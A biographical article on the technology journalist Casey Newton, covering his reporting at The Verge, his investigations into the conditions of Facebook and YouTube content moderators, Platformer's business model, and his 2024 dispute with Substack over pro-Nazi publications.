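# Casey Newton's career in journalism: The Verge, Platformer, Hard Fork and Machine Gods

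## Early reporting and the years at The Verge, 2002–2018

Casey Newton is an American technology journalist who founded and edits Platformer, an independent publication about technology companies and their power over public life. As of December 2026, he and the journalist Kevin Roose also host Machine Gods, a show about artificial intelligence from the US public radio network NPR. Newton has been a reporter since 2002 but came to Silicon Valley only in 2010, from a job covering state politics.

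### From the statehouse to Silicon Valley

Newton grew up in La Habra, California, and earned a bachelor's degree in journalism from Northwestern University in 2002. At The Arizona Republic, the daily newspaper in Phoenix, he covered the state legislature and followed technology as a hobby. By 2009 the recession had badly damaged Arizona's finances, and much of his reporting was about the budget. Around April of that year, he explained a dispute over Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, on Arizona PBS's *Journalists Roundtable*. Arizona had decided to check every six months whether recipients still qualified. Federal officials ruled that this changed the eligibility requirements, which states taking stimulus money had promised not to do. Arizona stood to lose $1.6 billion unless it reversed the decision.

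Newton returned to Arizona PBS in early 2010, after Democratic legislators who had held out for ten months helped Governor Jan Brewer put a sales tax increase before the voters. He also said that the state parks' annual budget had fallen from $26 million to $7.5 million in a year, and that without new money 21 of the 31 parks and recreation areas would close by the end of June.

Kristen Go, a former colleague at the Republic, then invited him to the San Francisco Chronicle to write about technology companies and their products. According to KCRW's *Casey Newton*, he moved to the city in 2010 to work on the paper's business desk and later became a senior writer at CNET, a technology news site.

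His best-known CNET story was a March 2013 scoop that Twitter had bought We Are Hunted, a music discovery service, and was building a separate music app. The app would suggest songs based partly on the accounts a user followed. MacRumors' *Twitter to Release Standalone 'Twitter Music' iOS App* (2013) relayed the details, including one source's expectation that the app could reach iPhones by the end of the month. The app missed that date, but the rest of the story held up. ETCentric's *Twitter Music* (2013) reported in mid-April that Twitter had released the app to a handful of "influencers", with a public release expected a week later.

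By then Newton had changed jobs. *CNET reporter joins The Verge* (Roush, 2013) reported on 26 March that he was leaving CNET to become a senior reporter at The Verge, a technology site that Vox Media had launched less than 18 months before. The company's notice cited the Twitter story and introduced him as the tallest reporter covering Silicon Valley.

### Silicon Valley editor

The Verge promoted Newton to Silicon Valley editor on 5 November 2014 (Roush, 2014, *The Verge names Silicon Valley editor*). Until then, editors in New York had overseen his reporting. A Silicon Valley editor leads a publication's technology industry coverage from the region, choosing which companies and stories to cover, hiring and directing reporters, and usually continuing to report. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, told Poynter, which covers the news business, that Newton had in effect been in charge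 for some time. The promotion came with a plan to hire, and The Verge also recruited Nitasha Tiku, the lead editor of the Silicon Valley gossip site Valleywag. Business Insider's *Valleywag Lead Editor Nitasha Tiku Joins The Verge* described her post as west coast senior editor alongside Newton.

Patel wanted coverage of "the culture and the companies of Silicon Valley" for general readers, without routine stories about funding rounds or investor meetings. He compared the difference between The Verge and the trade press to that between Vanity Fair and Variety. Newton said the site had never been afraid to name heroes and villains, and gave as an example an August 2014 story about Uber's attempts to undermine its competitors. WNYC's *Casey Newton appears in the following* lists a radio segment he did that month on Uber's recruitment of drivers from its rival Lyft. Uber's marketers called the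 tactic "shave the stache", after the pink moustaches on the grilles of Lyft drivers' cars.

Stories like that can make it harder for a reporter to get interviews, because public relations staff can reserve access for writers who have been kind to their clients. Newton joked to Poynter that he might miss Uber's holiday party, but he thought The Verge could take the risk. The site had 31 million unique visitors in September 2014, and he argued that companies felt they had to talk to a site with an audience that large. His newsletter would later reach a tiny fraction of that number, and companies would take notice of it because of who its readers were.

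Newton later judged the technology press of those years, himself included, too trusting. "Yeah, I think we were naive," he told Mathew Ingram of the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2019 (*Casey Newton on dismantling the platforms and taking Facebook’s cash*, 2019). Most reporters had covered social networks as feats of technology or as businesses, focusing on stock market listings and valuations. Newton's own Twitter Music scoop broadly fits that description. Some journalists and academics did see harassment and abuse coming, he said, but most of the press treated those problems as secondary to whether the companies would survive.

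Newton credits the 2016 US presidential election with changing how he covered social networks. Foreign actors had used Facebook, Twitter and other sites to spread propaganda, and the platforms' defences had proved weak. In The Verge's *The Interface*, a question-and-answer page about his newsletter, Newton wrote that before 2016 he had mainly worried that Facebook's News Feed, the ranked stream of posts each user sees, would crush most digital media companies. Afterwards he worried that social networks were undermining democracy. In *About Platformer*, he wrote that from 2017 he covered the platforms less as businesses and more as "quasi-states".

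Facebook resembled a state in some ways. It wrote and enforced rules for more people than any government does, and by 2019 it was preparing something like a court to hear disputes about them, but it had no voters to answer to. In *An Interview with Casey Newton from The Verge* (Danco, 2019), Newton said that in 2007 he had thought Facebook was a MySpace also-ran. By 2019 it had more than twice as many users as there are Catholics, and its own engineers could not fully explain the results of its algorithms.

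### The Interface

In October 2017 Newton started The Interface, a daily newsletter published by The Verge about social networks and democracy. Events were moving too fast to follow, so he wanted a way to organise each day's news for himself. The first people to sign up were other reporters on the same beat. The name refers to software design, which people blamed for the platforms' problems but also expected to fix them. It is also a pun, with "inter-face" meaning the space between Facebook and the world.

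An edition went out at 5pm Pacific time from Monday to Thursday, and on some Fridays. It opened with a column on the day's main event, followed by links to other people's journalism, sorted under headings. By July 2020, when The Verge last updated its description, one group of links covered news that might raise or lower the public's opinion of the big companies. "Governing" covered how states regulated platforms and how platforms regulated their users, and "Industry" covered business results and new products. Jokes from Twitter came at the end. Editions averaged 2,500 to 3,000 words, and when there was too much news, Newton held some of it for the next day. He found the links through Twitter, email, reader tips, academic papers and Techmeme, a site that ranks the day's technology headlines.

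Newton told Danco that he aimed The Interface at current and former employees of Facebook, Google, Twitter and Snap, because they were often in the best position to fix the problems he wrote about and could tell him things he did not know. Their attention also drew in the policy makers, journalists and other technology workers he wanted to reach. He turned down pitches that seemed unlikely to interest "the average social network product manager", and he kept the tone light because he thought nobody wanted to be screamed at in their inbox every day. By 2020 the newsletter had more than 20,000 subscribers, including executives at the companies it covered.

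A reporter who writes criticism for the people he is criticising may go easy on them because he needs their goodwill and their tips. Newton answered that insiders could use the criticism. On the Longform podcast in April 2019, he recalled a Facebook employee telling him that a harsh column "helps to make the case internally for changes we want to make". He argued that anyone who expects the platforms to survive should want them to get better. One employee's remark is thin evidence that columns changed anything at Facebook, and readers who think the company is beyond repair will not be persuaded. But Newton did not depend on the goodwill of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In September 2018, he used a long New Yorker profile of Zuckerberg to write about the limits of interviewing technology bosses, in *We won’t find out if Mark Zuckerberg can fix Facebook by asking*. A year later he had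 leaked audio of Zuckerberg speaking to staff. CJR picked up his report on a previously unpublished part, in which Zuckerberg discussed whether Facebook should follow the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. Zuckerberg thought most people wanted the company to step in rather than let all speech stand.

In the opinions he listed on The Verge's page about the newsletter, Newton both defended and criticized the technology companies. He thought television news had probably done democracy at least as much harm as social networks had. He saw no significant bias against conservatives on the big platforms. He wrote that nobody could say whether Russian interference had changed the 2016 result, but that the country should respond as if it had. He believed that most technology chief executives were intelligent, kind and hard-working, but that this was "largely beside the point" because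 the platforms had grown too large for the people running them to control. He also argued that a private messaging service like WhatsApp could have end-to-end encryption, which stops even the company from reading messages, or let messages spread virally, but should not do both.

In his newsletter, Newton read the coverage every day as a reporter with a single question in mind, chose what mattered and argued about it. This went beyond link roundups such as Techmeme, which already collected the industry's news around the clock. In Platformer in April 2026, he recalled that the backlash after the 2016 election had produced a glut of stories, and that a daily roundup on technology and democracy felt "genuinely novel on my beat". That is his own judgement, made years later, but the early sign-ups from rival reporters support it. Most publishers also still treated newsletters as an afterthought.

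He also had a career plan. In 2019 he told Danco that trust in institutions was falling while trust in individuals rose, so a journalist could gain a following by knowing one increasingly important subject very well. His model was Ezra Klein, who had blogged about health care for years before the Obama administration made it a national issue. Newton said he was running "the same playbook", with social networks in place of health care and a newsletter in place of a blog.

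The Interface, a newsletter that belonged to The Verge, began in 2017, and Newton founded Platformer in 2020, when he left the site. Some accounts mistakenly date Platformer to 2017, and Newton's own writing may have contributed to the confusion. In *About Platformer*, he gives 2020 as the founding date but also describes what "Platformer" covered "from 2017 to 2021", treating the two newsletters as one.

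### Content moderation and the 2019 interview

The Interface most often covered content moderation, which means deciding which posts a platform removes, limits or leaves up, and carrying out those decisions. A platform's trust and safety staff write the rules and oversee their enforcement. Software catches some violations and users report others, but many cases need review by a person, called a content moderator. In a July 2019 interview on the radio programme Fresh Air, carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2019), Newton said that moderators start by sitting at a workstation and clicking a button to show that they are ready to review. They then judge each post against the platform's rules.

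Platforms pay outside contractors to hire and manage many of the moderators who apply their rules. Facebook's contractors at first ran moderation sites outside the United States, but by 2019 they had opened some in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida. The arrangement lets a platform add thousands of moderators without employing them. It also puts another company between the platform and the moderators' working conditions, which Newton began investigating for The Verge in 2019.

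Newton linked moderation to the size of the platforms in an August 2019 interview with CJR. Ingram asked whether Zuckerberg and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, should be held personally responsible for the damage their companies had done. Newton did not see how they could be. He said lectures from Congress had achieved little, and he expected no more from fines. A company's board is supposed to dismiss a failing chief executive, but Zuckerberg controlled a majority of Facebook's shareholder votes.

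He was more definite about breaking up the companies. YouTube should be independent of Google, he said, and Facebook should spin out Instagram and WhatsApp. He argued that competition would bring consumers better products and create more friction for people trying to manipulate politics. With more networks, good and bad ideas might also spread more slowly, giving people time to think. The companies replied that a break-up would make disinformation and harassment harder to fight. Newton answered that none of the platforms had felt "existentially scary" until they got really big. That is a fair point about how much damage one company can do, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Each of the smaller companies would need its own defences, and foreign propagandists used Twitter in 2016 even though it was far smaller than Facebook.

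Although Newton was a critic of Facebook, he thought publishers should take its money. The company was planning to pay selected outlets as much as $3 million for articles to run in a news tab. Newton compared the payments to the fees that cable companies pay for good channels, and argued that publishers would get funding and readers would get news they could trust. Sceptics pointed out that Facebook had dropped such schemes before, and that the deals would favour large outlets and make the recipients dependent on the company. Newton conceded that the money would probably disappear eventually, but said the same of much of journalism's existing income. He had a weaker answer for the small publishers that Facebook would leave out.

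When Ingram asked how platforms could moderate billions of comments, Newton said moderation had been ineffective partly because companies treated moderators badly: "They're outsourced, underpaid, they work in conditions that are often filthy". Employers classed them as low-skilled even when they were making high-stakes decisions about public life. Some companies already gave their moderators better financial and mental health support than Facebook did. Newton suggested that Facebook and Twitter hire moderators directly, treat them as equals, and then check whether their work improved.

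## The investigations of Facebook and YouTube moderators, 2019–2020

Newton spent much of 2019 interviewing moderators for The Verge and published three long articles: "The Trauma Floor" in February, about a Facebook site in Phoenix; "Bodies in Seats" in June, about another in Tampa; and "The Terror Queue" in December, about moderators for Google and YouTube. In August, he said that platforms should treat moderators as equals, passing on what moderators had told him they wanted.

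Other journalists had reported on content moderation before Newton, and he credited Adrian Chen's 2014 Wired article on moderators' working conditions and later investigations of Facebook's rules by the Guardian, Motherboard and Radiolab. He added a close look inside the contractor sites that Facebook had begun opening in American cities in 2017. Vice, which publishes Motherboard, called his first article "a rare window into what it's actually like to be a Facebook contractor".

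### "The Trauma Floor"

For the first article, subtitled *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (2019), Newton spent three months interviewing a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a professional services company with about 1,000 Facebook moderators in Phoenix. All twelve had signed non-disclosure agreements that barred them from even acknowledging Facebook as a client. Newton used pseudonyms for everyone except two executives, Bob Duncan of Cognizant and Mark Davidson of Facebook.

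Moderators earned $15 an hour, or $28,800 a year. That was $4 an hour above Arizona's minimum wage, but the median Facebook employee received $240,000 a year in salary, bonuses and stock.

Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy above everything. A moderator whom Newton called Miguel reviewed up to 400 posts a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. He had to decide whether a post broke the rules and then select the correct reason, and a correct removal with the wrong reason counted against him. Each week Facebook picked 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 decisions at random. A second Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff checked some of those reviews. The target was 95% agreement, so Miguel could make only two or three mistakes in the sample before he missed the target and put his job at risk. The site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

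Miguel thought the number was fake. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct. Facebook also sent out official rule changes every other Wednesday and smaller guidance almost daily, often through Workplace, its internal social network, which did not show posts in chronological order. Six workers told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of their feed.

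Moderators had two 15-minute breaks, a 30-minute lunch and nine minutes of "wellness time" for stepping away after something upsetting. Toilet queues were so long that some people used their wellness time to go, until managers forbade it. Managers also told Muslim employees to stop praying during those nine minutes. Cognizant did not comment, though a person familiar with one case told Newton that the worker had asked for more than 40 minutes a day for prayer.

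A woman whom Newton called Chloe had her first panic attack during training, after she had to judge a video of a fatal stabbing in front of her class. She had more after she left the job. Randy, who had audited other moderators' decisions, had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and slept with a gun at his side. He had also come to believe some of the conspiracy videos he reviewed, including ones about the September 11 attacks. Others described coping at work with marijuana, sex and jokes about suicide. Cognizant stopped providing counselling to workers on the day they left.

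Duncan replied that recruiters showed applicants examples of what they would see, and he promised to investigate the safety and management problems. Facebook invited Newton to Phoenix, the first time it had let a reporter visit one of its American moderation sites. A spokeswoman told him that the stories he had heard did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. Five employees who volunteered to meet him said they felt safe and supported, and one said that most of the posts were "very mild". The site's manager sat beside them as they spoke. Facebook also pointed out that it paid contractors at least 20% above the minimum wage and provided full health benefits. Statt reported for The Verge, in *Facebook pledges to improve oversight of contractor firms amid rising criticism*, that after publication the company said it was working on better audits of its contractors.

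### "Bodies in Seats"

The Tampa article had stronger sourcing. Newton again interviewed 12 people, this time current and former moderators and managers. According to Packt Hub (2019), three of the former moderators, Shawn Speagle, Michelle Bennetti and Melynda Johnson, agreed to break their non-disclosure agreements and speak on the record. The agreements were 14 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Report reveals desperate working conditions of Facebook moderators*, and all three took a legal risk by talking.

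They did so partly because of the death of a colleague, Keith Utley. Utley, 42, had a heart attack at his desk during a night shift on 9 March 2018 and died soon afterwards in hospital, according to Moguldom's *Content Moderators Break Their NDAs To Expose Desperate Working Conditions At Facebook*. That he was at work at the time does not mean the work caused his heart attack.

Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that about 800 moderators worked at the Tampa site and that it regularly missed Facebook's accuracy target. The target was 98%, compared with the 95% Newton had reported in Phoenix. If Facebook sampled the same number of decisions in both cities, a Tampa moderator could make only one mistake a week and still meet the target. Pay started at $28,800 a year, as in Phoenix, and Digital Trends listed the same breaks, including nine minutes of wellness time.

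Workers described a filthy office. In one email, managers warned of "numerous incidents of theft", including food taken from the office refrigerator and vending machines. In a passage Techdirt reprinted, Bennetti said the content had not bothered her at first, but after a while she became withdrawn, depressed and anxious, and it began to affect her life at home.

In May, a month before the article, Facebook had announced that it would raise pay and improve care for some of its moderators. The Tampa report came too soon afterwards to prove that these changes were mere "band-aids", though Gizmodo Australia read it that way. It did show that the problems in Phoenix went beyond one bad local manager, since the same contractor had produced similar complaints 2,000 miles away.

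### "The Terror Queue"

In December Newton turned to Google and YouTube. He spoke to more than a dozen moderators, according to Input. Many worked for another contractor, Accenture, at an office in Austin that was Google's largest moderation site in the United States. YouTube sorted videos there into queues by type, such as copyright, hate and harassment, or violent extremism. YouTube said this let moderators build expertise, according to The Verge's *Google and YouTube moderators speak out*. It also meant the same people in the extremism queue watched killings every day. Accenture had recruited dozens of Arabic speakers for that queue since 2017, many of them recent immigrants who had worked as security guards or delivery drivers.

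In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2019), Newton said that some of Google's moderation was "relatively benign", such as removing spam or phony listings on Google Maps. YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, had promised to limit moderators to four hours of reviewing a day, but those in Austin had to do at least five, according to Tubefilter (2020). They also worked through breaks to keep up with the queue. Some reported panic attacks, depression or diagnosed PTSD after as little as six months. In SiliconANGLE's *YouTube content moderators complain of mental health problems* (2019), a moderator called Peter said that a co-worker had collapsed at work and then taken two months of unpaid leave.

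The most detailed account came from Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, whom Google had employed directly and who spoke under her own name. She joined the company's legal removals team in California at 23. According to an extract from The Verge republished by her later employer, the R Street Institute think tank, she earned $75,000 a year plus stock worth up to another $15,000. The job listing had said that she would see child abuse imagery for one or two hours a week. Because the team was short of staff, she had to review it most weeks, along with footage of the terrorist attacks in Paris and Nice. She had nightmares, hit a roommate who poked her from behind, and had a panic attack when she saw a line of preschool children holding a rope. Her manager asked her to step up her "productivity game".

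Soderberg-Rivkin's doctors diagnosed PTSD and chronic anxiety, and she took six months of paid medical leave, which Google's contractors did not get. Her case complicates Newton's proposal, made four months earlier, that platforms should hire moderators directly. Direct employment gave her better pay and time to recover, but it did not stop the job from making her ill. When she came back, her managers wanted her to return to her old targets.

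Accenture responded on 20 December, four days after the article, by telling its YouTube moderators to sign a document acknowledging that the work could give them PTSD. The Verge obtained a copy and reported on it in *YouTube moderators are being forced to sign a statement*. Gizmodo wrote that the form appeared to make workers responsible for any harm they suffered.

### What a dozen interviews can show

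The articles are good evidence of conditions at the sites. Managers set the pay, breaks and accuracy targets for everyone in the building, so matching accounts from a dozen people are probably enough to establish what they were. Davidson also confirmed a complaint that the software tracked when moderators left their desks, and called the practice standard for the industry.

They are much weaker evidence of how common trauma is. Newton's sources chose to talk to a reporter, and people hurt by the job had more reason to do so. The five volunteers in Phoenix, who spoke in front of their boss, were no more representative. Twelve people out of about 1,000 in Phoenix, or out of 800 in Tampa, are too few to establish a rate. Newton concluded that the work was taking "an ugly toll on many of its workers", which is fair as long as "many" does not mean "most".

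Better figures were still missing in May 2025, when The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) cited Cornell researchers who had found only a few recent studies that tried to measure or improve moderators' wellbeing. The nearest figures come from other jobs. In Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2018), lawyers for a former Facebook moderator cited a study that found symptoms of psychological trauma in a quarter of 600 employees of a US task force on internet crimes against children. That figure may not apply to moderators, who also see a great deal of spam and ranting.

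Other reporters found problems at sites Newton had not covered. Accenture also moderated content for Facebook in Austin, where HeraldNet reported that pay started at $16.50 an hour and some workers drove for Uber to make ends meet. In August 2019, moderators there told The Intercept (2019) that Accenture managers had pressed a counsellor to discuss a worker's confidential session. The counsellor refused and later resigned.

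### Cognizant leaves the business

On 30 October 2019 Cognizant announced that it would stop moderating content for Facebook and other platforms. Newton (2019), in *A Facebook content moderation vendor is quitting the business*, tied the decision to his two investigations, but the company did not. It told The Verge that some of its content work was "not in line with our strategic vision" and could "involve objectionable materials".

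The decision eliminated about 6,000 jobs, according to a Reuters figure that Fox News relayed, and cost Cognizant hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Few companies give up that much business over a strategic preference, and the announcement came four months after the second exposé, so the reporting was very likely a large part of the reason, though Cognizant never said so. The subheading of The Verge's *Why a top content moderation company quit the business* (2019) presented the layoffs as a sign of how hard the moderators' job was. Newton's sources had wanted better conditions, but Cognizant closed its sites in early 2020 without having fixed the conditions there.

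### The lawsuit and the settlement

According to Newton's biography on Platformer's *About* page, this work was a finalist for the 2020 National Magazine Award. A video version of the Tampa investigation won a prize from The Webby Awards the same year. The biography also says the work "helped lead to a $52 million settlement" with Facebook moderators who had developed PTSD, a claim that needs more care.

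Selena Scola sued Facebook in San Mateo County, California, on 21 September 2018, five months before "The Trauma Floor". She had worked in Facebook's own Silicon Valley offices from June 2017 to March 2018, through a staffing company called Pro Unlimited, and had no connection to Cognizant. Her lawyers argued that Facebook had helped write industry standards for protecting moderators and then ignored them. Those standards included mandatory counselling and a limit of four consecutive hours of disturbing material. The lawyers quoted a moderator who had spoken to the Guardian, and they withheld some of Scola's own experiences because she feared that Facebook would use a non-disclosure agreement against her. KFF Health News' *Former Facebook Content Moderator Files Lawsuit* recorded that several national newspapers covered the case that week. Newton mentioned in "The Trauma Floor" that the suit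 was "still unresolved".

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 7 February 2020. Newton reported it that March in *Facebook is nearing a settlement with its content moderators*, and both sides declined to comment. They announced the terms on 12 May. The deal covered 11,250 current and former moderators who had worked for Facebook's contractors in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida since 2015, according to Law & Crime's *Facebook to Pay $52 Million Settlement to Content Reviewers Who Developed PTSD*. Each would receive $1,000. Those with a qualifying diagnosis would also get money for treatment, and could claim up to $50,000 in damages if enough remained in the fund.

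The lawyers for the moderators in Facebook's $52 million settlement thought that about half the group might qualify for more than the basic payment of $1,000. After everyone had received that payment, the remaining money would have come to about $7,200 for each person in that half, before legal fees. By the time Judge V. Raymond Swope gave final approval in July 2021, the group had grown to more than 14,000 moderators but the fund had not increased, according to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021). Top Class Actions reported that the first payments went out that October.

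Facebook accepted no legal liability. It agreed to require its American contractors to offer coaching sessions with licensed counsellors, and to give moderators tools with more control over how they viewed disturbing images. But in June 2020, a month after the announcement, Accenture moderators told The Intercept (2020) that the company had increased their required hours and that its wellness programme was inadequate.

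The lawsuit came before the reporting, and there is no sign that the parties thought the reporting decided the outcome. The moderators' lawyers did not mention The Verge when they announced the deal, in Androvett's *Content Moderators Reach Class Settlement with Facebook for $52 Million*, or when the judge approved it. The best argument for Platformer's wording, "helped lead to", is that Scola had sued under California law over her time in Facebook's California offices, but the final deal also covered Arizona and Florida, where Newton had documented conditions in detail. His articles could plausibly have helped the lawyers find witnesses there or made Facebook less willing to face a trial, though neither effect is documented. Platformer's wording may be accurate, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the articles prompted the lawsuit.

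The link is clearer in a later lawsuit, which the same law firm filed against YouTube for a former moderator in September 2020. The Verge reported that the complaint cited the PTSD form Accenture had handed out after "The Terror Queue". In a Verge column on the lawsuit, Newton wrote that platforms had to choose between automated systems, which are "error-prone but invincible", and people, who are far more skilled but can be hurt by the job. He added that pressure on companies to remove more harmful posts, even for good reasons, also leads to more censorship.

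## Platformer as an independent publication, 2020–2026

In September 2020 Newton announced that he was leaving The Verge after seven years to start Platformer, a newsletter about social networks and their effects on the world. He published it through Substack, which hosts paid newsletters for a share of their revenue, and began regular editions on 5 October.

In his launch post in Platformer, he said he was leaving because journalism had suffered mass layoffs and he thought publishers had experimented too little with new ways to pay for it. He also argued that journalists could see technology companies more clearly if their publication did not depend on those companies for traffic or advertising. Platformer did without their advertising easily enough, but doing without their traffic was harder, and for its first three years it gained many of its readers through Twitter and Substack.

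The timing had more to do with his own circumstances. On The Rebooting, a podcast about the media business, Newton called himself "very risk-averse" and said that years of newspaper layoffs had left him expecting more, even at a company he loved working for. He also spent little during the pandemic, mostly on groceries. Roush (2024), in *Why tech journalist Newton launched a newsletter*, quoted him as saying that "everything I loved about journalism had gone away", including the newsroom and travel for stories.

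Vox Media let Newton keep the mailing list of The Interface, his newsletter at The Verge, because it had nobody ready to take over the newsletter. He had expected to leave the list behind. He stayed on as a contributing editor, and The Verge could still publish his columns. Platformer started with about 24,000 readers, some of whom had followed him for three years, an audience few journalists have when they quit a job to start a newsletter.

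### Subscriptions and advertising

Newton borrowed the basic design from Ben Thompson, whose newsletter Stratechery gives away one piece a week and charges for the rest. Platformer's paying readers got four issues a week for $10 a month or $100 a year. Newton encouraged people at technology companies to expense their subscriptions.

Newton turned down the kind of advance that Substack paid some writers to join, but he accepted a logo, a year of health insurance subsidies and legal support. He listed these benefits in Platformer when he left Substack. They were modest, but they came from a company he covered, and Platformer's ethics policy still discloses the design help and the health subsidy.

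Suppose 1,000 readers each pay $10 a month, for a total of $10,000. Substack keeps 10%, which leaves $9,000. The card processor Stripe takes about another 3%, according to NPR's *Tired Of The Social Media Rat Race*, so the writer receives about $8,700 a month, or $104,400 a year, before tax, health insurance and other costs. If all 1,000 readers chose the $100 annual plan instead, the writer would receive about $87,000 a year after the same fees.

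Roush (2020), in *What a tech reporter felt when he went out on his own*, reported that within weeks of going independent Newton had 30,000 people on his free list and almost 1,000 paying at least $10 a month. Newton later wrote that 1,000 subscribers at that price should cover most of a person's bills in any American city. That seems right for one person with no staff, but in Platformer's *What I learned from a year on Substack*, he also reported losing 3–4% of his paying readers each month. At that rate, a writer with 1,000 subscribers would have to find 360 to 480 new ones a year to keep the same number.

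Substack had suggested that about 10% of Newton's free readers might pay, and he thought they were loyal enough to make that easy. The actual share was closer to 5%, and was still about that in September 2023, when the free list had passed 155,000. That implies nearly 7,800 paying readers, who would bring in roughly $680,000 to $810,000 a year after fees if all paid full price. But Newton wrote in Platformer that month that at the current rate, subscriptions would probably never pay for another journalist.

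Newton therefore decided to try advertising, which he had turned down almost weekly in 2021. Platformer started by running a single advertisement in its free weekly edition. Its ethics policy bars companies that Platformer covers from advertising and gives advertisers no say over what it writes. Advertising brought in almost $100,000 in its first year, and by September 2025 Platformer had sold all its slots for the rest of the year.

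The rule addresses the most obvious conflict, taking money from Meta or OpenAI while publishing columns about them, but it does not exclude the wider industry. The April 2026 edition in which Newton explained how AI was changing his business carried an advertisement for Rovo, an AI product from the software company Atlassian. As Platformer covers more of AI, it will probably be able to accept money from fewer companies without an awkward overlap with its coverage.

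### Readers and staff

Newton has usually published Platformer's figures in a post each September.

| Date | Subscribers to the free edition | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020 | about 24,000 | Newton |
| September 2021 | 49,604 | Newton |
| September 2022 | just under 75,000 | Newton, with a first hire about to start |
| September 2023 | 155,355 | Newton, Zoë Schiffer and Lindsey Choo (part-time) |
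| September 2024 | 190,196 | Newton, Schiffer and Choo |
| September 2025 | about 200,000 | five jobs funded since 2020 |

In Platformer, Newton counted five jobs that readers had paid for since the launch: his own, those of three editorial employees, and that of a part-time assistant who handled customer support and advertising sales. Platformer did not necessarily employ all five people at once. Schiffer, the managing editor, left for Wired in 2024. Ella Markianos joined as a fellow in September 2025, with support from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. By November 2026 the masthead listed Newton, Choo and Markianos. Newton said in 2023 that he wanted a "Scooby gang" of about five people, and Platformer is still smaller than that.

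### The main scoops

Newton learned in his first year that Platformer was "a hits business". Subscriptions jumped when he took readers inside a company in crisis, while most columns made little difference. Analysis could also sell subscriptions. In August 2022, he wrote about a man who said he had been wrongly accused of sharing child abuse material, a case The New York Times had already covered, and 29 people became paying subscribers within a day. Those subscriptions were worth $2,900 before fees at the annual price, but Newton mentioned the result in Platformer partly because it was unusual.

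Platformer's most prominent early story was about Basecamp, a small software company whose founders tried to end political discussion at work in 2021. Newton traced the ban to an internal argument over a list of customers' names that employees had found funny. The ban was partly a response to staff criticism of the company, though it had looked like a general policy about politics. Newton had earlier been the first to report the details of the email that led to the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google, and a congressional inquiry later cited his article.

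Schiffer joined in 2022, as Elon Musk was taking over Twitter. She and Newton covered the mass layoffs from the first day. They also reported that Musk had fired an engineer because fewer people were seeing Musk's tweets, and that he had a system built to show his tweets to people first. Those stories showed how directly an owner could change a social network's ranking to suit himself, which outsiders could only have guessed at from their own feeds. The Online News Association named Platformer a finalist for its breaking news and technology reporting awards in 2023. Platformer's audience doubled that year, which Newton credited partly to Substack's recommendations and to Hard Fork, his podcast with The New York Times.

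Two scoops from 2026 show how far Newton's beat had moved. In January he exposed a supposed whistleblower whose viral post made accusations about the food delivery business. The man had tried to support his story with AI-generated evidence, according to a summary in Platformer. Commenting on the post without investigating it would have spread a hoax. The same winter Platformer revealed that OpenAI had shut its mission alignment team, which was meant to promote the company's stated aim of making AI benefit all of humanity. The closure is evidence about how OpenAI organised that work, but it does not on its own establish that the company did less of it.

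### The Substack dispute

The dispute began in November 2023, when Jonathan M. Katz, a college classmate of Newton's, reported in The Atlantic on white supremacists and Nazis who were using Substack. Then 247 Substack writers signed an open letter asking the company to clarify its policies. Co-founder Hamish McKenzie replied on 21 December that Substack did not like Nazis either, but would not remove them or stop them earning money unless they made credible threats of violence. He argued that censorship made such ideas worse and that open debate was the best way to weaken them.

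Newton thought this was a reasonable position in many circumstances, and he had tolerated anti-vaccine writers on Substack for years. But in Platformer's *Why Substack is at a crossroads*, he argued that Substack was no longer simple publishing software, which nobody blames for what its users write. It now encouraged writers to recommend one another and sent users a ranked digest of posts. In April 2023 it had also launched Notes, a Twitter-like social network. An extremist could use those features to build an audience and then charge for subscriptions, and Substack would keep 10%. By then dozens of Platformer's paying readers had cancelled, and one wrote that they did not want to fund Nazis.

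Newton said on a content moderation podcast, Stanford Law School's *MC 1/19*, that he and Schiffer asked journalists and extremism researchers for the worst publications they knew of on Substack. They received about 40 and spent several days of their winter break reading them. Many promoted other kinds of extremism, such as the "great replacement" conspiracy theory, but seven openly supported the Nazis of the 1930s. These praised Hitler or reprinted parts of *Mein Kampf*, and one published a love letter to Heinrich Himmler. Substack had already removed one, so Platformer sent the company the other six on 4 January 2024.

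Substack removed five of the six publications after concluding that they broke its existing rules against inciting violence. It did not promise to look for others, but said it would keep reviewing publications case by case. Newton took this to mean that he could keep finding Nazi publications for the company without pay.

The headline of his first report on the decision, on 8 January, said that Substack would remove Nazi publications, but the report left out how many. HotAir's *Platformer Deplatforms Itself* (2024) criticised him for this after the journalist Jesse Singal obtained the company's full message. HotAir is a conservative site with little sympathy for Newton's position, but it was right about the omission. Readers needed the number to judge the size of the problem, and without it they could easily mistake the headline for a change of policy. According to Pixel Envy's *Platformer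 Is the Latest Newsletter to Leave Substack*, Newton later corrected some wording he regretted.

Many critics thought Newton was making a fuss over six blogs. He admitted on the Stanford podcast that six was "not a lot" and that this had made the decision harder. But he wanted Substack to commit publicly to seeking out and removing pro-Nazi material, and he wrote in *Why Platformer is leaving Substack* that the dispute had never been about a few publications. If a company would not make that commitment, he saw no reason to expect it to act against any other hateful movement.

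Nobody knew how many such publications there were. One Man and His Blog's *Substack really has a Nazi problem now* (2024) describes searching for about an hour and struggling to find any beyond those Katz had named, though it agrees that the policy mattered more than the scale. Pixel Envy reports easily finding a dozen with thousands of readers each. Both searches were casual and may have used different definitions. Newton's six are good evidence that Substack was hosting material that broke its own rules, but they are a poor guide to how common it was, because they came from a hand-picked list and had to meet a very narrow test.

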